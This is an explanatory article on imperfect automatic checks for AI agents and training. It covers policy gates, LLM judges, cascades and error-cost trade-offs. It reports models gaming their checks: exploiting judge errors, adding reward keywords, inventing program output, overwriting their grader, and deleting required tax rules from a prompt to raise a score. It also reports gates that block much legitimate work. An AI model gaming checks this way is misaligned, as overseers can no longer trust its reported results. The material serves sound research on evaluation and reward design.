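| Sankar and colleagues | A model drafts the rules and people correct them, before deployment; a model judges consent during the conversation | Forbidden calls carried out fell from at least 33 to 0 | 164 of 1,702 stopped calls broke only rules stricter than the policy | 72.7% to 70.9% |
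| Ravindran and Deochake | Researchers, when they write the rules | All 14 forbidden scenarios blocked | None of 6 allowed scenarios | Not measured |

Hand-written rules can be badly wrong. The baggage gate, one of four hand-written gates, blocked 42 writes, and 40 of them were in the reference. But the gate that checks whether a cancellation is allowed blocked 161 writes, none of which were in the reference, and it accounts for nearly all of the gain in task success. A block can also count as a mistake when the gate has applied its rule correctly. A third gate blocks writes to any record that the agent hasn't read, and 20 of its blocks count as mistakes because the reference contains the same write, even though the agent hadn't read the record.

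The gain of 12.4 percentage points was for GPT-4o mini, and a second set of runs three times as large showed almost the same gain (12.3 points). With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

With the NOMOS gate, the airline agent made 116 writes, compared with 353 without it. It still solved more tasks, because most of the missing writes would have been violations. The rise in tasks solved, from 39.2% to 47.6%, could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the agent became more consistent, as its chance of solving the same task three times in a row rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. The gate produces no error or warning when the compiler misses a clause.

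LeanGuard's count of zero violations is guaranteed, because the gate allows only calls that satisfy its rules, and Sankar and colleagues used the same rules to count violations. An LLM judge that read the original policy, a more independent measure, found a violation in 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with it. Some of the violations it found with the gate involved requirements that the researchers hadn't formalised, and others were the judge's mistakes. Task success fell by 3.8 points when the gate only refused calls. It fell by 1.8 points when the gate also told the agent which rule a call had broken, a drop that could be due to chance.

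ToolGuardian's result separates interpreting a policy from applying it. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same facts to their logic rules, to a conventional program and to a language model with the rules in its prompt. All three handled all 20 scenarios correctly, so once people had settled the rules and the facts, it made no difference what applied them. When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but kept the facts, the model wrongly blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one. The published scores imply that only six should have been allowed, so the model blocked two thirds of the legitimate work. The test was small, though, and the researchers had designed the scenarios together with the rules.

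### A model that interprets the policy at every call

The alternative is to have a model interpret the policy text each time. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,374 episodes, half of which contained a violation. Its policies include limits on transfers and a rule that users may access only their own records. In every violation the agent used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a list of banned tools would have caught none of them.

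The table compares an agent that had the policy in its instructions with a separate guard, a model that reads the policy and each proposed call before the call runs. It gives results for scenarios similar to those used in training and for new groups of scenarios.

| System | Violations carried out, similar / new | Valid requests rejected, similar / new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
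| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as a guard, before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B as a guard, after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard did better than the agent on both kinds of error. But training also at least doubled the number of valid requests it rejected. The study measured only whether a call was blocked, so it doesn't show how either system affected task success.

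These policies are also well suited to strict checks. Shang and colleagues kept a test case only if an executable rule could reach a definite verdict on it. They didn't compare the guard with a complete set of such rules, so the study can't show whether the guard is better or worse than a strict gate. The guard's advantage is that it can work from a written policy that nobody has turned into code.

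A trained guard also contains an earlier interpretation, the one used to label its training examples. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 3,311 examples for the first guard, and executable rules checked the same examples. The rules classified 1,095 as violations, but Claude labelled 180 of those as compliant. Claude also labelled 11 examples as violations that the rules classified as compliant, and the rules gave no result for another 275. The researchers haven't settled which labels were correct in all these cases. A second guard, trained on labels from the rules, let through more violations than the first (11.4% on similar scenarios) and rejected fewer valid requests (6.5%). Whichever labels the developers choose, the interpretation ends up in the model's weights, where it's harder to inspect than a written rule.

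For a more direct comparison on the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues built a verifier in which a language model read the whole dialogue before each write. Task success was 47.2% with the verifier and 47.6% with the gate, but the verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and made them 74% longer on average. Results also depended on the model. With a model that ran on the researchers' own computers, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five attempts under the verifier, compared with 32% under the gate.

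### What a proof certifies

LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker that can verify mathematical statements about code. A model drafted 45 rules from the benchmark's policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The gate allows a call only if all four of these conditions hold:

- At least one permit covers the call.
- Every requirement that applies to it is met.
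- No prohibition applies to it.
- The software evaluated all the rules without an error.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal definition of these conditions. This rules out a class of programming errors. For example, some rules require the agent to read a record before changing it, and the proof guarantees that the program evaluates "before" as the definition specifies.

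The proof can't show that the rules match the airline's policy, because the English text isn't part of the theorem. With either version of the basic-economy rule above in LeanGuard, the same theorem would hold and guarantee that the gate enforces that version. The researchers acknowledge that the proofs don't catch mistakes in formalising the policy. The guarantee also assumes that the software reports the state of the database correctly.

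LeanGuard can also search for a small change to a blocked call and prove that the rules would allow the new version. In a test on recorded conversations, it found such a change for 88 of the 252 calls it had blocked because of their argument values, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. The agent later made the same change itself in 22 of those 88 cases, and 16 of the 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The proof shows that the rules allow the new call, but whether the call still does what the customer wanted depends on another rule, in which someone has defined which edits preserve the customer's intent.

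The same problem affects mathematics, where people use Lean most. Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks of problems translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. If a translation leaves out a condition, a system may prove a different statement from the one intended, and the proof checker will still accept the proof. Lean's conventions can cause such mistakes. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks in 2026 and reported 4,833 findings. This count is not the share of problems that are faulty.

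### Interpreting once, in advance

Writing the rule beforehand lets people compare it with the policy and test it before it affects a customer. Yu and colleagues, who developed NOMOS, caught one serious mistake this way. A telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. When they replayed the rule on recorded conversations, they found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations.

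The same test missed the basic-economy error because it warns only when the gate would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. The gate would have refused 72% (31 of 43) of the calls to the tool that updates flights, and most of those refusals were about confirmation. A test like this can find a rule that reverses the policy, but it may miss one that is wrong only in a minority of cases.

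The main drawback of a strict rule is that it repeats its mistake every time. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are for a permitted cabin upgrade from basic economy. The rule refuses all 20, and refuses them again if the customers retry. An LLM judge that wrongly refused 2% of valid requests at random would also turn away about 20 people, but nearly all of them would succeed on a second attempt. Retrying would help less with real judges, because a judge like Im's nearly always repeats its verdict.

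A mistranslated rule also stays wrong when it is reused with another agent. The ten airline rules compiled for NOMOS, including the one with the basic-economy error, were reused with a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, and raised its task success from 22.8% to 46.8%.

But a consistent mistake is easier to find and correct. NOMOS names the rule and the policy sentence each time it refuses a call, so repeated complaints about upgrades would all point to the same line. Correcting that line would fix every later case. A judge's mistakes can be spread over many kinds of request, and a new prompt that fixes some of them may cause others.

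A rule can block legitimate work even when it is translated faithfully. For AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that restricts the assistant to people, channels and links that the user has named. Enforcing it cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Much of the assistant's legitimate work involved acting on links and names it found in messages, which the rule can't distinguish from an attacker's. The researchers needed a different policy, which a better compiler could not have supplied.

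Interpreting in advance therefore works best when the policy depends on recorded facts and people test what it allows as well as what it forbids. They should write those tests from the policy itself, because the hand-written airline rules contained the same mistake as the compiled rule. For the basic-economy sentence, the tests would include a change of flight, which the gate should block, and a cabin upgrade on the same flights, which it should allow. Another test should cover a customer who upgrades first and then asks to change the flights. The sentence leaves unclear whether the upgraded flights still count as basic economy, so the airline has to decide before anyone can write the rule.

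## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect check?

When a check's verdicts serve as training rewards, its errors change the model. The harm depends on how often the check is wrong and whether the model can learn to cause those errors.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning with an automatic check, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, to the same question. The check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

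Let a be the check's false-acceptance rate and r its false-rejection rate. A correct answer then earns 1 − r on average, and a wrong answer earns a. The training signal comes from the difference between them:

J = (1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

A perfect check has a J of 1. The error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 give a J of 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the rule-based checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the LLM judge. If half the answers in a group are correct, a correct answer scores 0.5 above the group's average under a perfect check, compared with an average of 0.448 above it under the rule-based checker and 0.251 under the judge. The judge's errors roughly halve the signal, so training would need roughly twice as many steps.

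Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out from this, in *Rate or Fate?*, that over a whole training run the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. They tested this by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping the check's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

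| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

In theory, every positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and a lower J only makes training slower. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the runs with a lower J were still behind. Many developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. The final accuracy then depends on J, according to the same theory.

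The training method may partly explain why the two checks with a J of 0.3 led to different results. The method divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gap between correct and wrong answers becomes J / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the average reward. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the gap is about 1.56 under the check whose only errors are rejecting correct answers, and 0.68 under the check whose only errors are accepting wrong ones. The order reverses once the model gets most answers right. By this formula, a strict check is better for questions the model rarely solves.

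### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The calculation of J assumes that a check's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. This means every correct answer must have the same chance of rejection, whatever its form, and a mistake on one answer must not make a mistake on the next more likely. Real checkers break this assumption. For example, a parser that can't read sets will reject every correct answer written as a set.

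Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the dependence between verifier errors in 24,998 groups of eight maths answers from one small Qwen model. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. Eight verdicts with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones under the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). The correlation was almost zero for answers with units but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the question, which all eight answers share, and Xin did not separate this from other causes.

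The choice of strict checker made little difference on these outputs. Xin compared four rule-based configurations in pairs, and at most 0.83% of groups contained an answer that one configuration would have encouraged and the other discouraged. Most of the answers were cleanly written, unlike the rewrites in Xin's earlier audit.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error a check can make. An error is random if, among correct answers and among incorrect ones, its probability doesn't depend on the question or the answer's form. It is systematic if its probability depends on some property of the question or answer, such as the answer's layout. When a check systematically accepts wrong answers that have a certain property, a model can exploit the error if it can learn to produce that property.

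Random errors keep the same rates throughout training, but if an error is exploitable, the false-acceptance rate, a, rises as the model learns to cause it, so J can fall. If every wrong answer eventually passes, a equals 1 and J cannot be above zero, however high it was at the start.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where software can always compute the right answer. They added errors to the reward but measured progress with the correct check. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each model solved after training, averaged over 16 attempts.

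| Errors added to the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic: rejects correct answers in a common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Exploitable: accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Exploitable: accepts any answer with a harmless keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
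| Exploitable: accepts any answer with a keyword tied to bad working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the check rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false rejections did almost no damage because the models stopped using the layout that the check rejected.

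The exploitable errors had much worse effects. When the check accepted approximate answers, its false-acceptance rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so learning stalled and accuracy plateaued. The harmless keyword had a similar effect, since the models added it to otherwise sound solutions. The models used the other keyword when they pretended to run a program and invented its output. Training rewarded this habit until they could no longer do the arithmetic, which Egashira and colleagues call collapse.

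To predict which features cause a collapse, they measured each feature's conditional advantage, which is how far answers with that feature score above or below their group's average on the correct check. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time choosing a different three-word phrase and having the imperfect check accept any answer that contained it. One phrase appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and the model's final accuracy was 2%. Another had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and the model stopped using it and reached 89%. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to a plateau.

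The check's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will turn out. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that passed by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. The check made fewer mistakes and had a higher initial J, but the models trained against it ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

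The results held for OLMo3-32B and across three repeated runs of the main experiments. A version of Qwen that had already been trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to approximate matching. It collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, one part in 10,000, where it plateaued. The cascade that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 in Xin's audit used the same tolerance.

When a correct check was used in one step out of ten, progress was only delayed, rather than stopping at a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using the correct check in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the feature that the faulty check rewarded and combined it with correct working.

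### A rule checker and a fine-tuned judge as rewards

Errors that researchers design may be easier to exploit than those of real checks. Huang and colleagues compared real checks by training Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with three rewards. The first was Math-Verify alone. The other two were cascades, in which a small language model rechecked every answer that Math-Verify had rejected. One cascade used an ordinary model, and the other used the same model fine-tuned as a judge. On a fixed set of rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the model's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

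| Reward | Average score on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% |
| Math-Verify, then the ordinary model | 57.3% |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6% |

Training with the more accurate judge produced the weaker model. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the cascade with the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, but GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers did not, and its ratings later fell steeply. The model had learned to write outputs that the judge accepted even though they contained no meaningful answer. The table doesn't show the later collapse in ratings because it gives each run's best score.

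The ordinary model that Huang and colleagues used as a judge also accepted many deliberately misleading answers when they tested it. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to discover the judge's errors. xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of the misleading answers. During training, its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.4 percentage points.

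### The cost of false rejections

A strict check avoids many exploitable errors, but its false rejections reduce what the model learns. The ordinary cascade's lead of 2.3 points over Math-Verify did not shrink with longer training. The lead was larger, at 3.6 points, on the broader WebInstruct-Verified questions, where Math-Verify rejects far more correct answers. The cascade's extra model calls made training take 25.7% longer.

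Xu and colleagues found a similar loss of performance from false rejections when they added TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that adding TinyV raised the average from 51.82% to 54.46% and increased the time per step by 6%. TinyV's false-acceptance rate is unknown. The loss was much larger in an experiment by Cai and colleagues with artificial false rejections tied to the answer's format. The model reached 20.4%, compared with 31.2% when the training method corrected for the estimated rejection rate.

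These harms have limits because a model can adapt to the format that a check accepts. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which was the wrong language for its developers, and then improved at arithmetic. A model cannot adapt if the check rejects every answer in a subject, because no change of format will earn a reward.

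A more accurate checker doesn't always improve training much. The xVerify paper reports that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but added only 0.8 points when used as a training reward. One possible reason is that the model had already learned to write answers in a form that Math-Verify could read.

### How much error models tolerate

Several experiments suggest that a check can be wrong quite often without doing much harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors, though the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of almost 3 points. At 30%, the loss was about 2 points.

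Reversing a whole group is a mild error. If it happens with probability p, the expected signal is 1 − 2p times the original, which still points in the right direction when p is below one half. With a 10% error rate in each case, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, compared with 86.4% for reversing individual answers and 85.4% for reversing individual test results. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors every time a question came up, so a mistake on one pass could cancel out on the next, whereas a real checker would usually make the same mistake again.

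Their results were less reassuring with LLM judges, which had to predict whether a program would pass its tests. Training reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% when the software ran the tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the small judge accepted were less often correct. During training with the small judge, the scores it gave kept rising while the model's true performance fell. Each judge had only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

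Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

Wrong reference answers do more damage than some early studies suggested. Zhu and Kang (2026) found that the supposedly all-wrong training data in those studies contained correct answers. After they removed these, training on wrong answers lowered performance by 8–10%, and the improved training methods they tested didn't reduce this drop. The wrong answers were a model's mistakes, so they were not random.

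### When a strict rule tests the wrong thing

A model can exploit a fixed rule that tests only a stand-in for what the developers want. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Helff and colleagues on puzzles in which a model must find the general rule behind a set of examples. The checker, a deterministic program, tested only whether the model's output classified the examples correctly. Models learned to list the classifications one by one instead of finding the general rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The reward and the true score began to diverge after about 250 steps. A checker that also tested the general rule on altered examples removed nearly all of this gap, but a stricter comparison would not have helped.

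Strict checks also fail if the model can change them. In a test by Wu and Tang, a model that could overwrite the program that graded it did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its true success rate fell to 1.2%.

Other faults in strict checks do little harm. Zhang (2026) trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. This raised the training reward by 8.37 points but did not affect accuracy on separate problems, and the tests did not accept wrong programs more often over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to get wrong programs accepted.

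Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often the check errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. The pattern is consistent, but the evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. This is a serious limitation because Qwen models can improve under rewards that contain no information. When Shao and colleagues trained one with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

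Defences are also poorly tested. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. None of the 58 studies trained a model against a check on an agent's actions, such as checking the state of a database after a refund.

### Tuning prompts against a judge

The closest evidence on agents comes from systems that rewrite a model's instructions without changing its weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), one language model repeatedly edits an agent's prompt, and the software keeps the edits that raise the agent's score. The agents review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code.

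In one case, the agent had to explain why a contract clause broke a policy, and an LLM judge compared its explanation with a person's. The model that edited the agent's prompt added vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

Wrong labels had a similar effect. A software bug had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge counted this as an error. The editing model then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

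Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. Over four rounds of changes to the scoring criteria for code, the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above its starting level of 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% only when Wahi had the judge write its reasons before its score. The reference scores were also imperfect, because a model had produced 39 of the 54.

Wahi therefore uses strict checks that a language model can't overrule. Before an edit takes effect, software confirms that the prompt still produces output in the required format, that the edit isn't too large, and that it adds no instruction to read files. A language model then reviews the edit. Each test set can also include a case that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score shows that answers have leaked. Such a case exposed agents that had read stored answers and scored 100% on a set where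 the true result was 68.1%.

Wahi counts 13 edits or results that the strict checks stopped or reversed over about 50 rounds. At least one is doubtful, because Wahi also writes that only a human review caught it. In that case, an edit had deleted a judge's scoring criteria, and the judge's replies became unreadable. A deterministic rule in the software then silently replaced each missing score with a 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the human average, and this error made the broken prompt win.

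The study reports on one developer's systems, using test sets of 9 to 100 cases and mostly single runs, and does not compare the same system with and without the strict checks. One advantage of prompt tuning over training is that people can read the edited instructions and notice that the tax rules are missing, whereas a habit in a model's weights shows up only in its behaviour.

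## When is a strict check worth its false rejections?

A strict check often rejects more good outputs than a semantic check and accepts fewer bad ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent produces bad outputs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### A rule for comparing two checks

Let p be the share of outputs that are bad, meaning wrong or forbidden. With a for the check's false-acceptance rate and r for its false-rejection rate, the expected cost per output is:

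cost = p × a × (cost of a false acceptance) + (1 − p) × r × (cost of a false rejection)

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are bad. A strict check rejects all the bad actions and 10% of the good ones, giving 98 false rejections. A lenient semantic check accepts 30% of the bad actions and rejects 2% of the good ones, giving 6 false acceptances and about 20 false rejections. The strict check prevents 6 false acceptances but adds about 78 false rejections, so it is the better choice if one false acceptance does more harm than about 13 false rejections.

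For any two checks of this kind, the break-even ratio between the two costs is:

(1 − p) / p × (strict r − lenient r) / (lenient a − strict a)

The company could also run no check and let all 20 bad actions through. The lenient check stops 14 of them but makes 20 false rejections, so it is better than no check only if a false acceptance is more than 1.4 times as harmful as a false rejection. It remains the best option up to a ratio of 13, above which the strict check is best.

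If a wrongly held refund costs a shop 10 dollars in staff time and goodwill, the strict check is worth using for refunds where a mistake would lose more than about 130 dollars. The lenient check is enough for smaller amounts. This assumes the error rates are the same for large and small refunds.

The ratio also depends heavily on how many of the agent's actions are bad. If only 2 of the 1,000 actions were bad, a false acceptance would have to be 133 times as harmful as a false rejection before the strict check did less harm overall. If 200 were bad, the two errors would only have to be about equally harmful. A strict check therefore becomes harder to justify as an agent improves, unless the remaining mistakes are more serious or an attacker can raise the share of bad actions at will.

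### The rule applied to Im's evaluators

The same calculation works for the four evaluators that Im compared on customer-service conversations. Im reports their errors as shares of all conversations, so the figures already include p. Per 1,000 conversations, they are:

| Evaluator | Wrong handling passed | Correct handling failed |
|---|---|---|
| End-state scoring | 70 | 112 |
| One-bit rule | 216 | 19 |
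| LLM judge | 399 | 18 |
| Policy judge | 378 | 0 |

End-state scoring makes 329 fewer false acceptances than the LLM judge and 94 more false rejections, so it is the better choice unless a false rejection is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false acceptance. Compared with the policy judge, the threshold is 2.75 times. The one-bit rule makes 183 fewer false acceptances than the LLM judge and only one more false rejection, so it is better under almost any weighting of the two errors.

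A stronger judge doesn't change the choice here. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made 131 false acceptances and 132 false rejections per 1,000 conversations, more of each than end-state scoring did.

These results come from agents that handled about 43% of requests wrongly. If the evaluators kept the same error rates with an agent that was wrong only 2% of the time, end-state scoring would be better than the LLM judge only if a false acceptance were more than about 11 times as harmful as a false rejection. A company that chose an evaluator based on a benchmark with weak agents could therefore choose badly for a strong one.

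End-state scoring also needs a reference for every task, which a company has for its test cases but not for live requests. In testing, a false acceptance may lead the company to release an agent with an unnoticed fault, while a false rejection makes an engineer spend time looking for a fault that isn't there. Most companies would probably consider the false acceptance worse.

### Cascades

Many developers run a strict check first and send its rejections to an LLM judge, hoping to recover the good outputs without giving up the strict check's protection. With the invented error rates above, and assuming that the two checks err independently, the results for the 1,000 actions are:

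| Arrangement | Bad actions accepted (of 20) | Good actions rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict check alone | 0 | 98 |
| Judge alone | 6 | 20 |
| Accept if either check accepts | 6 | 2 |
| Accept only if both accept | 0 | 116 |

If the judge can overrule a rejection, false rejections fall to 0.2%, but false acceptances return to 30% because the judge reviews every bad action that the strict check stopped and can let it through. This cascade is better than the judge alone, and it saves money because the judge reviews only 118 of the 1,000 actions. But the strict check alone is still better if a false acceptance does more than 16 times as much harm as a false rejection.

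Requiring both checks to accept gives 0% false acceptances and 11.8% false rejections. In this example, adding the judge only increases false rejections, because the strict check already catches every bad action. The judge would help if it could catch bad actions that the strict check missed. Suppose the strict check accepted 2 of the 20 bad actions. Adding the judge would cut that to an average of 0.6 and add about 18 false rejections, which is worthwhile if a false acceptance is more than about 13 times as bad as a false rejection.

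The 0.2% false-rejection rate assumes that the strict check and the judge make errors independently. If the strict check also rejected every good action that the judge rejects, the cascade, which accepts an action if either one accepts it, would reject 2% of good actions. The false-acceptance rate would still be 30%, because the strict check accepts no bad actions, so all false acceptances come from the judge.

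*StudyBench* uses only rules to compute the reward when a model trains on its physics problems, so that the model can't learn to exploit a judge. For the leaderboard, it adds its DeepSeek judge to recover correct answers that the rules reject. These are mostly rearranged equations, intervals written as inequalities, numbers within tolerance and short phrases. On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the rules and the judge almost always agree.

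This division makes sense, because a finished model on a leaderboard usually can't adapt to the judge's mistakes. But the leaderboard still depends on the judge's accuracy, which nobody measured. If the judge accepted 5% of the wrong answers it saw and all of the correct ones, about 220 of the 1,753 answers it recovered would be wrong.

Xu and colleagues made the opposite choice and used a semantic second stage during training. They trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers that the checker had rejected and half wrong answers. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict was too slow to use in training.

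With Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the benefit appeared on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for rules to check. The score there rose from 58.64% to 68.68%, while the average gain on the other three benchmarks was about 0.2 points. An LLM judge marked HardVerify-Math and the rule-based checker marked the others, so it's unclear how much of the difference between these gains comes from the marking. The rules may have rejected correct answers that the TinyV-trained model wrote in unusual forms, or the judge may have accepted some wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average gain on the other three benchmarks was 1.6 points.

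### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A check can have a third outcome besides accepting and rejecting. Anthropic recommends letting an LLM judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. A gate can then hold the action until a person has looked at it, so a false rejection leads to a delay and a few minutes of someone's time instead of a lost refund.

Suppose a person reviews everything the strict check rejects in the invented example. That is 118 of every 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad and 98 are false rejections. If the reviewer always decides correctly, no mistakes remain. Review is better than letting the rejections stand as long as the burden of one review is less than about 83% of the harm from one false rejection.

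An LLM judge saves the reviewer little work here. If the gate blocked actions that both checks rejected and sent a person only those where the two checks disagreed, that person would still have 102 actions to review. Only 6 of those would be bad, and a reviewer who sees 16 valid requests for every bad one may start approving them out of habit.

The workload also depends on how hard the cases are. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that sends uncertain verdicts to a stronger model instead of a person. The first judge, a commercial service called JEV, returns only a probability for each possible verdict. If its highest probability is below a threshold, OpenAI's GPT-6 decides.

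On 1,610 pairs of answers, the cascade passed 31% to GPT-6. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. But it passed on 25% of pairs on the easier of two benchmarks, 65% on the harder one and 74% on two new sets of questions. If a company had people review the cases passed on, at five minutes each, they would spend between 21 and 62 hours for every 1,000 cases the cascade checked.

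Escalation also fails when a judge is confident and wrong. JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 in between 12% and 21% of its errors on these comparisons. Its confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. On long prose with no reference, every LLM judge in the study performed close to chance but was still confident.

A second judge may not catch the first one's confident mistakes either. Li and colleagues cite work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so the independence assumed in the table above is optimistic for a cascade of two language models. A strict check of a database and a judge reading a conversation are less likely to share errors, though both can rest on the same misreading of the policy.

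Setting the threshold requires labelled cases from the company's own work. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best had a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing by the lower end of a confidence interval reduced that risk to about 5%.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to set a judge's thresholds with a statistical guarantee. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence. If it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict and flags the case for a person. The method uses human labels to set the thresholds so that the error rate on the cases the judge does decide stays below a chosen limit. The experiments left out the flagged cases instead of having people review them, so the results don't show how well human reviewers would handle them.

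A gate needs a separate limit on false acceptances as well as a limit on its overall error rate. In the invented example, a judge that accepted all 1,000 actions would be wrong about only 2% of them, so it would meet a 2% limit on overall errors without blocking any actions.

People can also review changes in behaviour instead of individual uncertain cases. Im suggests that a company replay its test conversations with each new version of an agent, apply the one-bit rule to the records and send a person only the conversations whose result has changed. This keeps the workload small, but reviewers won't see errors that both versions make.

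### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

When a judge's verdicts add up to a score, a team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the total without knowing which verdicts are wrong. If θ is the true share of correct outputs, the judge passes most of the correct ones and some of the wrong ones:

observed pass rate = θ × (1 − r) + (1 − θ) × a

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

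Suppose a judge accepts 80% of an agent's outputs, and its error rates are known: it accepts 34% of wrong outputs and rejects 2% of correct ones. The share of outputs that are actually correct is then (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34 − 0.02) = 0.46 / 0.64, or about 72%.

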